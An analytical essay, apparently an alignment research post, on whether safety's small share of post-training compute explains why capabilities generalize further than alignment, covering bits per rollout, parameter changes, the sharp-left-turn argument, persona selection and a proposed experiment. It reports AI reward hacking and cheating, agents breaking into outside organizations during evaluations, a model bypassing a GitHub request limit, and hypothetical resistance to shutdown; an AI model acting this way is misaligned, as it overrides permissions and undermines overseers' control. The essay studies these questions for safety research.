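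## Does compute measure how much training shapes a model?

A thousand well-chosen examples can change what a model refuses, so a small share of compute doesn't have to mean a small influence. Capability RL, by contrast, may use a lot of compute to teach the model relatively little. The philosopher Toby Ord argued this in October 2025 in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, an essay for Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. If he is right, a breakdown of post-training by FLOP exaggerates how much capability RL shapes a model.

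### Counting bits

Ord compares types of training by how much information they give the model to learn from, measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. In pretraining, the model predicts a token and is then given the real one. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so the model can learn at most that much from each token. Once it has learned how common each token is, it can learn about 11 bits. Once it also predicts well from context, it can learn only about 3, which Ord takes as typical for most of pretraining.

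In RL on checkable tasks, the model writes a whole rollout and then learns only whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit when the model succeeds half the time, 0.47 bits when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and 0.08 bits at 99%. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token. For long agentic tasks, Ord guesses a length of a million tokens, which gives at most a millionth of a bit per token. A token takes 6 FLOP per parameter in pretraining and about 8 to 10 in RL, so the gap is similar per FLOP. Ord concludes that RL on such tasks offers something like a millionth as much information per FLOP as pretraining.

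John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines gave a more exact version of the argument in *LoRA Without Regret* (September 2025). In the simplest policy gradient method, the family of algorithms that includes GRPO, the update after one rollout is

update = advantage × ∇ log P(rollout)

The second factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that rollout more likely. A developer could calculate this direction before checking the answer. The reward affects the update only through the advantage, a single number for how much better than average the rollout was, so the update can't contain more information about the reward than that number does. The update can still change the model a lot, because it raises or lowers the probability of every token in the rollout.

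R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, for example, carried at most 5.3 million bits of reward information. Suppose DeepSeek had instead trained the same model on ten million tokens of text about values, such as explanations of why an agent should respect a user's limits. Schulman puts the usual information in training text at about 1 bit per token, so this text would carry about 10 million bits. One pass through it would take

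10 million × 6 × 37 billion ≈ 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

R1-Zero's training took an estimated 8 to 13 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 4,000 to 6,000 times as much, for roughly half as many bits. Several assumptions affect this comparison:

- Text that resembles what the model would write anyway is less surprising. At 0.1 bits per token, the ten million tokens carry only a million bits.
- The count covers one pass. Reading the same text again adds much less.
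- R1-Zero got the full 5.3 million bits only if it succeeded half the time. At a steady 90% success rate it got about 2.5 million.
- The bits in the text cover everything in it, including the choice of words. If one bit in a hundred concerns values, the text carries 100,000 useful bits. That is a fiftieth of R1-Zero's maximum, though still roughly 70 to 110 times as much per FLOP.

Ord's figure of 3 bits per token is uncertain too. He checks it against GPT-4, which he assumes has a trillion parameters and was trained on ten trillion tokens. Such a model could store 3 bits per token if it used all of its roughly 30 bits of storage per parameter. But Schulman cites research in which networks stored only about 2 bits per parameter, enough for 0.2 bits per token. At that rate, a model still retains 200,000 times as much from a pretraining token as the maximum it could get from a token of a million-token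 task.

### Why a few bits can matter a lot

Ord warns that these are upper limits, and that some information is worth far more than other information. Someone training a programmer nearly always cares whether a program works, and hardly ever cares how a hasty forum comment was worded.

Beren Millidge builds on this point in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He notes that RL often improves a model noticeably within ten steps. At R1-Zero's batch size, ten steps supply at most 5,120 bits. He thinks so few bits can be enough because nearly all of them concern success at the task, whereas most of what a model learns from ordinary text is irrelevant to that task. As evidence, he says that RL works better than training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts, even though imitation provides a signal on every token. The data are similar, so the difference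 must come from the objective.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small a useful change to a model can be. They froze a Qwen model with about 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 numbers, which adjusted the rest of the model through fixed matrices. RL on 7,500 school mathematics problems raised accuracy from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate worked solutions raised it only to 83%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, or 208 bits, while the roughly 90,000 rollouts could have supplied up to 90,000 bits. The researchers argue that features of an answer that affect the reward repeatedly occur with high rewards, while irrelevant features average out. Imitation training doesn't indicate which parts of a solution matter.

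The gain from 76% may partly reflect learning the expected answer format, since another table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% on these problems. Qwen's pretraining data may also have included similar problems. But on a harder set of six tests, training only 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training every parameter. Researchers at the investment firm Bridgewater (2026) say, however, that RL with so few parameters often does poorly, so they first train a full model and then distill it into a change of a few kilobytes.

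Other replies dispute the limit of one bit, and the blog post *sft v rl* (2025) collects several of them. Rishabh Agarwal points out that confirming a one-in-a-million solution should change a model more than confirming a common one. Such a success carries about 20 bits, but the model needs about a million attempts to get it, so the average is about 0.00002 bits per attempt. Susan Zhang's stronger reply is that the limit applies only when the developer scores the rollout as a whole, so scoring each step or token lifts it. NVIDIA had teacher models score every token for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Ord doubts that partial credit for a task would give a model more than a few useful bits.

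RL also produces text for later models to imitate. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes RL as a way to make synthetic data, where a developer uses compute to find good solutions and then trains the model to predict them. DeepSeek's supervised data for R1 included about 4 billion tokens of reasoning. At 1 bit per token, a model from another family could learn about 4 billion bits from that data, hundreds of times what R1-Zero learned from its rewards. But most of that information comes from the model that wrote the solutions. Choosing the best of four attempts adds only 2 bits, however long the attempt is.

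Small changes from RL can add up over a long task, though Ord's argument also seems to imply that RL can't teach a model much that is new. Suppose a task takes 12 steps and the base model gets each one right 20% of the time. It then completes the task about once in 240 million attempts, which in practice means never. If RL on shorter tasks raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model completes the long task 28% of the time. Whether this is a new skill or a more reliable old one depends partly on how "new skill" is defined. Millidge agrees with Patel that the model must succeed sometimes before RL can help, which is why developers first train models on text that resembles the tasks.

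Game-playing systems are a poor guide to how much a system can learn from so few bits. Ord cites DeepMind's Go and Atari programs as examples of RL going far beyond human ability in a narrow field. But as a reader pointed out in a comment on Patel's site, AlphaGo learned by imitating a version of itself that had more time to search for moves, which gave it hundreds of bits per rollout.

Developers' budgets are further evidence that RL's bits are valuable to them. A company that wants the best model for its money should move compute from pretraining to RL until an extra unit would improve the model equally in either. If RL gave only a millionth of pretraining's benefit, its share of compute would have stayed tiny. This shows that RL is commercially useful, but it is weaker evidence of how much RL affects a model's values.

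### How much RL changes the parameters

Another way to estimate influence is to compare a model's parameters before and after training. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) did this for published models and found that 68.5% to 96% of parameters were effectively unchanged after RL, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In R1-Zero, 86% were unchanged even after thousands of training steps. *The Path Not Taken* (2025), which accounted for rounding more carefully, found 36% to 92% unchanged after RL and usually 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

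Rounding explains much of this pattern. Training systems usually keep a precise 32-bit copy of each parameter but run the model on a rounded 16-bit copy. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, explain that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a parameter's value disappears in the rounded copy. A parameter of 0.02 has to change by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes. A typical RL step changes it by about 0.000003, so this takes about 26 steps in the same direction. The paper found that about 99% of the rounded values stayed the same after each step, even though training computed a change for about 99% of the parameters. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that only 0.54% of parameters in the precise copy were unchanged after an update.

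RL therefore changes nearly every parameter by a tiny amount, and the total change is also small. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that the overall distance between the parameters before and after training was substantially smaller for RL than for supervised fine-tuning in both models it tested. These results may understate the effect of the longest current runs, because *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the fraction of unchanged parameters falls as RL continues.

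Schulman's experiments show how small RL's change to a model can be without losing performance. He used LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small add-on to each of its matrices. With the smallest possible add-on, about 3 million parameters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RL on mathematics worked as well as training the whole model. This fits the count of bits, since about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each supply at most 320,000 bits, fewer than the add-on's number of parameters. He predicted that LoRA could also reproduce R1-Zero's results, but did not test this.

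LoRA also shows that FLOP don't measure how much training shapes a model. Schulman calculates that LoRA takes slightly more than two-thirds as many FLOP per training pass as ordinary fine-tuning. Two developers could teach a model the same skill equally well, one with LoRA and the other with ordinary fine-tuning, and the second would report about 50% more training compute, excluding the compute used to generate rollouts.

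Millidge notes that a small change in a model's parameters can still produce a large change in its behaviour. This is especially important for dispositions, such as whether a model tries to pass a test honestly or by cheating. That could depend on a very small part of what the model has learned, while its knowledge of French towns takes up far more space and has no bearing on safety.

### The same count for safety training

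Safety and preference training provide just as little information when they use RL. R1's safety stage had about 17,000 rollouts, or about 17,000 bits at one bit each. The reward model's score can carry more than one bit, but the reward model learned what is safe from its own pretraining and 106,000 "safe" or "unsafe" labels, each carrying at most one bit. A preference judgment between two answers written by the model being trained also carries at most one bit.

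Safety's share of training is slightly larger when measured in bits than in FLOP because its rollouts are short. At one bit per rollout, safety accounts for about 1.9% of the bits in R1's second RL stage, the same as its share of rollouts, but only about 0.5% of the tokens. This difference disappears if the model already behaves well, because each safety rollout carries only 0.29 bits when the model gives a safe answer 95% of the time.

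Safety training by imitation provides far more information than RL does. Olmo 3 Think's supervised data contained an estimated 127 million tokens of safety examples, or about 127 million bits at 1 bit per token. One pass of its RL had about 840,000 rollouts, which provided at most 1 bit each. By this count, the model got about 150 times as much information from safety examples as from all its RL, although the safety examples took only about 2% as much compute. Safety's share of all the bits is still only about 1.1%, compared with 0.7% of the compute, because capability examples provide just as much information per token.

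The fraction of parameters changed doesn't distinguish the two kinds of training either. Mukherjee and colleagues found that preference training with DPO changed 18.6% of the parameters of Tülu 3 8B, a slightly larger fraction than the 14% that changed in R1-Zero. This comparison shows that the number of changed parameters is a poor measure of training's influence, but it doesn't show that preference training had more influence, because the models differ in size and training settings.

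Bits also fail to measure the quality of safety data, which mattered more than the amount in Anthropic's experiments.

### Better measures of influence

A developer could count the **distinct situations** the model practised in. Harmlessness makes up 7% to 8% of the prompts on DeepSeek's RL list, over ten times its estimated share of R1's post-training FLOP. Ord's guess about RL is a reason to prefer this measure. He thinks RL's lack of information will make its gains narrow, with models improving on what developers train them for and much less elsewhere. But someone has to decide which situations count as different. A hundred ethical dilemmas may be more varied than a thousand algebra problems that all use the same few methods. The count also doesn't show whether the model learned the right lesson, or anything at all.

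**Change in behaviour.** Developers can compare the probabilities a model gives to its responses before and after training. The usual measure is KL divergence, the average of

log₂(probability after / probability before)

over responses from the trained model. To isolate the effect of safety training, a developer could train one copy with it and one without, and compare the two. This measures an effect on the model directly, but it treats all differences alike. If a model goes from refusing a dangerous request half the time to refusing it 99% of the time, the divergence is about 0.9 bits. If it goes from opening 1% of its answers with "Certainly" to opening 90% that way, the divergence is about 5.5 bits. The result also depends on the prompts, and a sample of ordinary conversations would miss a change that appears only when an agent finds a password.

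**Survival.** A safety behaviour has little lasting influence if the next stage of training removes it. Let A be the rate of harmful answers before safety training, B the rate just after it, and C the rate after later capability training. The fraction of the improvement that survives is

(A − C) / (A − B)

If the rate falls from 50% to 10% and then rises to 20%, three-quarters of the improvement remains. Published results often lack one of these three numbers. For example, reasoning training made the Qwen model behind s1.1-32B less safe, but without the rate from before Qwen's original safety training, we can't calculate what fraction of the improvement remained.

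Evidence from the parameters is ambiguous about whether the effects of one training run survive a later one. Mukherjee and colleagues found that different RL runs change many of the same parameters, more than chance would predict. *Sparsity Curse* found that the changes from two RL runs point in almost unrelated directions. This is weak evidence that one run does not undo another, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are also almost unrelated. A developer still has to test whether the behaviour survives.

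Whether a trained behavior survives also depends on the training that follows. A habit of refusing may last through a long run on mathematics, where nothing discourages it, then weaken in agentic training, where every refusal loses a reward. A high score can therefore mean either that safety training instilled the habit firmly or that later training never discouraged it.

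## Does the imbalance support the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment?

The imbalance in compute only weakly supports the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. A small safety share could explain why a model's good conduct breaks down in unfamiliar situations, but then developers could fix the problem with more safety training. The original argument for the claim is more pessimistic and doesn't depend on compute budgets.

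### Why the gap might remain at equal spending

Soares illustrated his claim with a fictional company called OpenMind, which trains an AI system in many games and simulations. The system pursues the goals its operators describe, lets certain characters remove it from a game, avoids strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft, and answers moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then the system becomes good at problems far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering. The way it learned to weigh evidence still works on these problems, but its learned willingness to be shut down doesn't carry over, because staying switched on helps with almost any goal.

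His explanation is that a simple logical structure underlies good reasoning everywhere, so almost any task can teach it, but that structure doesn't determine which goals the system uses it to pursue. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it made them enjoy food and sex because that helped them do so. Their descendants landed on the moon, though natural selection had never favoured skill at building rockets. They also invented condoms, which let them enjoy sex without passing on their genes.

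*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review by Steven Byrnes, quotes Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky on the same difference: "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." Yudkowsky argues that reality doesn't correct a wrong goal in this way. On this view, capabilities would generalize further than alignment even if developers used as much compute for safety as for capabilities.

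*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire in 2026, compares two flaws in training. Suppose flawed data teaches a model that answers to logarithm problems nearly always start with the digit 2. When the model later relies on this habit to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, the results are inconsistent, so it looks for the mistake and learns to distrust the habit. Now suppose that training meant to make the model nice also rewards it for making users psychologically dependent. The model may notice that it wants this, but it can judge the desire only by the values it already has, and no failed calculation will expose the problem.

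The essay also argues that careless training damages values more than skills. An engineer who accidentally trained a model on the Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather data would still add to the model's knowledge. But rewarding agreeableness more than sincerity gives the model a different character from the one intended, and the engineer may not notice.

*Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model, part 1* (Krakovna, Varma and colleagues, 2022) breaks Soares's scenario into three claims: capabilities generalize to many new domains, alignment techniques that used to work then fail, and people can't intervene to prevent or correct this. Someone could accept that capabilities generalize further than alignment and still reject the third claim. The paper also describes ways a system could become more capable without further training. It might accumulate knowledge by writing notes for itself, or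 come to understand its own situation and make better plans with skills it already had. The gap would then open after training, and giving safety a larger share of post-training compute would help only if the effects lasted as the system changed.

Byrnes's review presents good objections to the structural version from Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, who argue that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Byrnes doesn't know how to make a super-plague, for example, but he is against making one. If developers can teach such preferences at all, they can teach preferences about things that no model can do yet. Byrnes thinks the disagreement depends partly on how closely people supervise the AI. When people review each new option, they can keep correcting the model. If it develops new technologies and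 ideas on its own for a long time, it will face choices that nobody anticipated when training it.

A reader of Soares's essay questioned the timing, arguing that a system might master science long before it starts to resist shutdown, even if accurate thinking and the determined pursuit of goals both have a simple logical structure. As an analogy, the reader imagined someone before the industrial revolution who knew that matter and energy are fundamentally the same, and concluded that people who harnessed huge amounts of energy would soon create huge amounts of matter. The physics would have been right, but the prediction would have failed because even a huge amount of energy converts into very little matter.

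Preference training also gives the model feedback on its conduct, so bad goals do get some correction, but only where the judge notices a problem. In the OpenAI experiments on reward models, the true score fell while the judge's score was still rising. This is some evidence that feedback on values is less reliable than feedback from a program that checks an answer.

### The argument from the budget

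On the contingent version of the gap thesis, alignment generalizes less because it gets less training. People debating Soares's claim in 2022 gave economic reasons to expect this. Better capabilities bring in more money than better alignment, at least at first, and data about the world is cheaper than data about what people want. To get from the compute figures to this version, one needs three premises:

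1. Capability RL receives far more compute than safety training.
2. The more compute developers use to train a trait, the further the trait generalizes.
3. Nothing else makes the model aligned.

The premise that safety training gets far less compute than capability RL is probably true. Safety training took less than 1% of R1's post-training compute, and the middle estimate of its share of a large developer's RL run was about 0.25%.

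More compute probably does not make a trait generalize further. Anthropic's small dataset of ethical advice worked as well as a far larger one that resembled the test, and the large SafeChain dataset made several models less safe. Ord calculates that capability RL gives a model little information per FLOP, so its huge compute budget may not produce correspondingly broad skills. More compute is more likely to help generalization when the kind of data stays the same, since Anthropic reduced misconduct further by enlarging one of its datasets.

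Alignment almost certainly has sources other than safety post-training. Ai2's extended RL run made Olmo 3.1 safer without a separate safety reward, and in another study, pretraining on text about well-behaved AI made models less misaligned.

That pretraining study, *Alignment Pretraining*, also shows why safety compute can fail to prevent misalignment. The model with the extra text became slightly more misaligned after post-training, even though post-training included the safety data from Olmo 3. Tice and colleagues attribute this to the safety data being mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, whereas the pretraining text was about risks such as deception and power-seeking. All of that safety data counts toward the narrow share, so a developer could double it, report twice the share, and still have an agent that deceives its supervisors.

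So the budget argument doesn't establish the contingent version of the claim, although underspending may explain part of the gap. That explanation is most plausible for agents on long tasks, where violations are rare and each attempt uses a lot of compute.

A small safety share also doesn't show which version is right, because we would expect one either way. If good values are hard to check automatically, as the structural version implies, developers will use most of their compute on tasks that are easy to check. Suppose someone considers the two versions equally likely, and thinks a share below 1% was about 90% likely under either. They should still consider the versions equally likely after learning that the share is 0.25%.

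But the imbalance weakens some of the evidence for the structural version. If an agent has had hardly any practice at respecting limits during long tasks and breaks into a computer system it should have left alone, the failure may only show that it was undertrained. The same failure would be much stronger evidence that alignment is inherently fragile if the developer had already tried a hundred times as much training of that kind.

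If underspending explains the gap, a developer can close it by moving compute to safety, and the structural version of the claim becomes less convincing for systems like today's. But if the gap persists as the safety share rises, the structural version gains support, and spending more on the same methods may do little except improve scores on familiar tests.

### Whether safety training has to be part of capability training

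Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the AI 2027 forecast, suspects that the fraction of training aimed at a goal matters less than whether that training also produced the model's capabilities. He compares training to teaching a child values. Making a student write "I won't do X" a hundred times usually achieves nothing, and a single high school ethics class rarely changes how anyone lives. But a child raised Catholic, with Catholic school, weekly church and constant talk about Catholic morality, is fairly likely to become a committed Catholic. Larsen thinks current alignment training is closest to the ethics class.

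Larsen prefers to explain the contrast between a Catholic upbringing and an ethics class by where habits are learned, rather than by the upbringing's much larger share of childhood. The habits that guide a model through a long task will probably be the ones it acquired while learning to complete long tasks. If that training ignored ethics, separate training in ethics may have little influence on those habits.

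Suppose two developers each devote 5% of post-training compute to safety. One trains its model on conversations about moral dilemmas, and the other on difficult programming tasks where the model earns the reward only if it also respects the user's permissions. On Larsen's view, the second model should behave much better as an agent, even though both developers report the same share.

People who discussed the idea with Larsen raised several problems. One is that even a perfect reward for programming tasks puts little pressure on the values that matter most. Nothing a model does in an isolated coding exercise threatens human control, so it can earn the same reward whether or not it cares about human control. A model that doesn't care might then ignore human control in real work, where its actions do affect that control.

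Alternatively, training may work best when it resembles the situations in which people will use the model, whether or not it teaches skills. A student writing lines on a blackboard is in a very different situation from one tempted to break a rule. Developers can put a model in realistic situations more easily than a teacher can put a student in them, so they might get good results from safety training that adds nothing to the model's capabilities. Realistic situations are harder to create for the most dangerous uses. A model that manages thousands of its own copies, under instructions to do research as fast as possible while staying safe and legal, will have had no training that closely resembles the job.

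It may also be possible to separate a model's skills from its motives. A person can learn negotiating tactics from an unscrupulous colleague and use them for a good cause. Careful alignment training before and after capability RL might lead a model to use what it has learned only in acceptable ways. Narrow training can affect behaviour far outside its subject, which gives some reason for hope, but the known examples include emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour made models behave worse in general.

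Larsen's hypothesis also doesn't specify which training stage produced the capabilities. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used far less compute than V3's pretraining, and the model couldn't have solved anything without the knowledge from pretraining. If most of a model's capabilities come from pretraining, the hypothesis implies that most of its values should too.

### Whether there is too much capability RL

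*We need to RL less*, a 2026 forum post, blames the capability training itself. Developers get the most improvement from tasks that a model will probably fail on a single attempt but pass at least once in 64. According to the post, a model under this much pressure is pushed to pursue only the score. The post relies partly on Anthropic's work on what the company calls functional emotions. In that work, when a model keeps failing at a task that seems impossible, a pattern of internal activity resembling desperation appears, and this pattern is linked to cheating. The post proposes choosing tasks that the model passes about once in four tries.

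If this is right, a developer could improve alignment without adding safety training. Suppose it uses 99.75 units of compute for capability RL and 0.25 for safety, then cuts capability RL to 50 units. The safety share doubles to about 0.5%, but the improvement comes from the reduced pressure of capability RL, not from the larger share.

The post offers little evidence. Its main examples are this summer's incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organizations during evaluations. The post says OpenAI's model hacked Hugging Face to find the answer to its task, whereas METR concluded in August, after an investigation, that the agents seemed mainly interested in how the scorer worked. Either motive fits a preoccupation with scores, but we can't tell whether hard training tasks caused it, because there is no comparable model trained only on easier ones.

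A commenter gave an example of what developers would be giving up. They had asked Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's models, how a mechanic in a video game worked. After searching online without finding an answer, the model found the game's code, got around a limit on requests to GitHub, downloaded 84 MB of decompiled source and read through it to find the answer. This persistence is very useful, but getting around a limit to finish a task is also a mild form of the behaviour the post criticises.

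Another commenter proposed a comparison with made-up numbers. Suppose each hard task, which the model passes about 1.5% of the time, adds 0.0001 to an index of capability and 0.0001 to an index of misalignment. Each easier task, which it passes about 25% of the time, adds 0.00001 to capability and 0.000001 to misalignment. To gain one point of capability, a developer needs either 10,000 hard tasks or 100,000 easier ones:

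| | Hard tasks | Easier tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number needed | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Gain in capability | 1 | 1 |
| Gain in misalignment | 1 | 0.1 |

The developer that chose easier tasks would have a less misaligned model. It would also use ten times as much compute on capability RL, if each task took the same amount. If it left its safety training unchanged, its safety share would fall from 0.25% to about 0.025%, so the safer model would have the lower share.

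Nobody has tested these numbers, and the commenter doubted that anyone knows how to settle the matter. Easier tasks would at least waste fewer rollouts. An algorithm like GRPO learns nothing from a task when every attempt fails. With 16 attempts per task, that happens about 78% of the time if the model passes the task once in 64 tries on average, but only 1% of the time if it passes once in four.

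### Whether the character comes from pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an account of training that would make a small safety share much less worrying. In this account, a model learns to simulate many kinds of characters during pretraining because it has to predict text by and about many kinds of people. Post-training then brings out and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. A user is talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing.

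If this account is right, safety training only has to select a character that already has good values, which may take very little training. Choosing one character from a million equally likely ones takes only about 20 bits of information, and R1's safety stage had roughly 17,000 rollouts. The model learned what honest people are like during pretraining, so the compute for that isn't counted in the safety share.

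The persona account challenges both versions of the gap thesis. Soares treats a capable system's goal as a free parameter, but a model that mostly simulates human characters starts with a much narrower range of likely goals. The contingent version also loses support, because a good character could carry over to new situations even if developers used little compute to select it. Marks and colleagues recommend adding positive examples of AI characters to the training data, and the results of *Alignment Pretraining* suggest this could work.

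Selection can also go wrong when a model earns rewards by cheating. Training may then bring out the kind of character who cheats, who would probably behave badly in other ways too. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that changing how its training framed such cheating changed how far the misbehaviour spread. One possible reason is that cheating with permission isn't dishonest, so training is less likely to select a dishonest character.

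Changing the framing takes almost no compute, since twenty extra tokens of instructions add only about 0.05% to an agent's rollout of 42,000 tokens. A developer could therefore change how a model generalizes while the share of post-training compute that goes to safety stays almost the same. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that this share matters most.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a current model's behaviour the persona account explains, and they leave open whether post-training also gives models goals that don't belong to any character. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter presentation of the work, mentions the worry that longer and more intensive post-training could make models less like personas, and notes that post-training grew substantially during 2025.

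If that worry is justified, the total amount of capability RL matters more than safety's share of post-training compute. If a developer multiplied both capability RL and safety training by ten, safety's share would stay the same. But the model would move further from the human characters it learned in pretraining, and the extra safety training might or might not make up for this.

### An experiment that could separate the versions

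A developer could test the two versions by holding total post-training compute fixed, varying the safety share, and measuring both capability and alignment in unfamiliar situations. No one appears to have published such an experiment on a model trained with large-scale capability RL.

The measurement needs some care, because ten points on a mathematics test aren't comparable with ten points on a safety test. One solution is to measure what fraction of each improvement carries over:

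transfer = improvement in unfamiliar situations / improvement in familiar situations

gap = transfer of capability − transfer of alignment

Suppose post-training raises a model's score by 40 points on the kinds of tasks it practised and by 24 points on unfamiliar ones. Capability transfer is then 24/40, or 0.6. If the rate of violations falls by 50 points in familiar situations and by 15 in unfamiliar ones, alignment transfer is 15/50, or 0.3, and the gap between the two is 0.3. The next table uses invented numbers to show two sets of results the developer might get.

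| Safety share | Gap, if underspending explains it | Gap, if it is structural |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 0.28 |

Safety's share of compute is so small that the developer can increase it a lot without taking much from capability training. Going from 0.25% to 5% multiplies safety compute by 20 and reduces capability compute by less than 5%. Going to 20% would still leave capability RL with four-fifths of its compute. Because gains from capability RL grow roughly with the logarithm of compute, the model should lose only about a tenth of what a tenfold increase in that compute would have added.

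The additional safety compute has to go to new and varied situations, or the developer might only discover that training on the same thousand refusals stops helping. The unfamiliar tests should differ in kind from the training. For instance, if the model practised respecting file permissions while programming, a good test would be whether it stays within a spending limit while booking travel. The tests would have to be realistic enough that the model doesn't behave well simply because the situation looks like a test.

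The same experiment can test Larsen's hypothesis. At each share, one group of models would get its safety training in separate conversations, and another would get it inside the long tasks that teach agentic skills. If he is right, the second group should have a much smaller gap at the same share. Four shares, two training methods and three repetitions make 24 runs. The repetitions are necessary because differences between otherwise similar runs can hide an effect, as Anthropic found when it compared two versions of Mythos 5.

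The compute is affordable for a well-funded research group. Supervised fine-tuning and one pass of RL for Olmo 3 Think 7B took an estimated 205 billion FLOP per parameter, so 24 such runs would take

24 × 205 billion × 7 billion ≈ 3.4 × 10²² FLOP.

If H100s run at 10% of their peak speed and cost $2 an hour, that is about 96,000 GPU-hours, or $190,000. Designing the environments and checking the results would probably cost more.

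Repeating all the runs from a base model trained on extra text about well-behaved AI would test the persona account. If pretraining determines most of the character, the choice of base model should change the gap more than the safety share does. Another set of runs could test whether *We need to RL less* is right about the cause of reward hacking, by replacing the hardest capability tasks with easier ones and training until the models are equally capable.

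If the gap shrank steadily as the share rose, that would be strong evidence for the contingent version, at least for models of that size. If the gap didn't shrink, the result would be harder to interpret, because the safety data might have been poor. The structural version would gain much support only if several quite different kinds of safety training failed in the same way.

Soares would probably not be reassured by a good result. He expects models to improve on many measures of alignment before their alignment fails, and he wrote in 2022 that he wouldn't count correct answers to moral questions as evidence against his view. He acknowledged that, inconveniently, people who doubt his prediction may keep doubting it until it is too late. A model with 7 billion parameters is also far less capable than the models whose alignment he expects to fail.

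Repeating the experiment with larger models would address part of this problem. If a 20% safety share closed the gap at 7 billion parameters but only halved it at 70 billion, safety spending would be helping, but the underlying problem would be growing with capability, as the structural version predicts. With the same amount of training data, the 24 runs at 70 billion parameters would take ten times as much compute and cost about $1.9 million.
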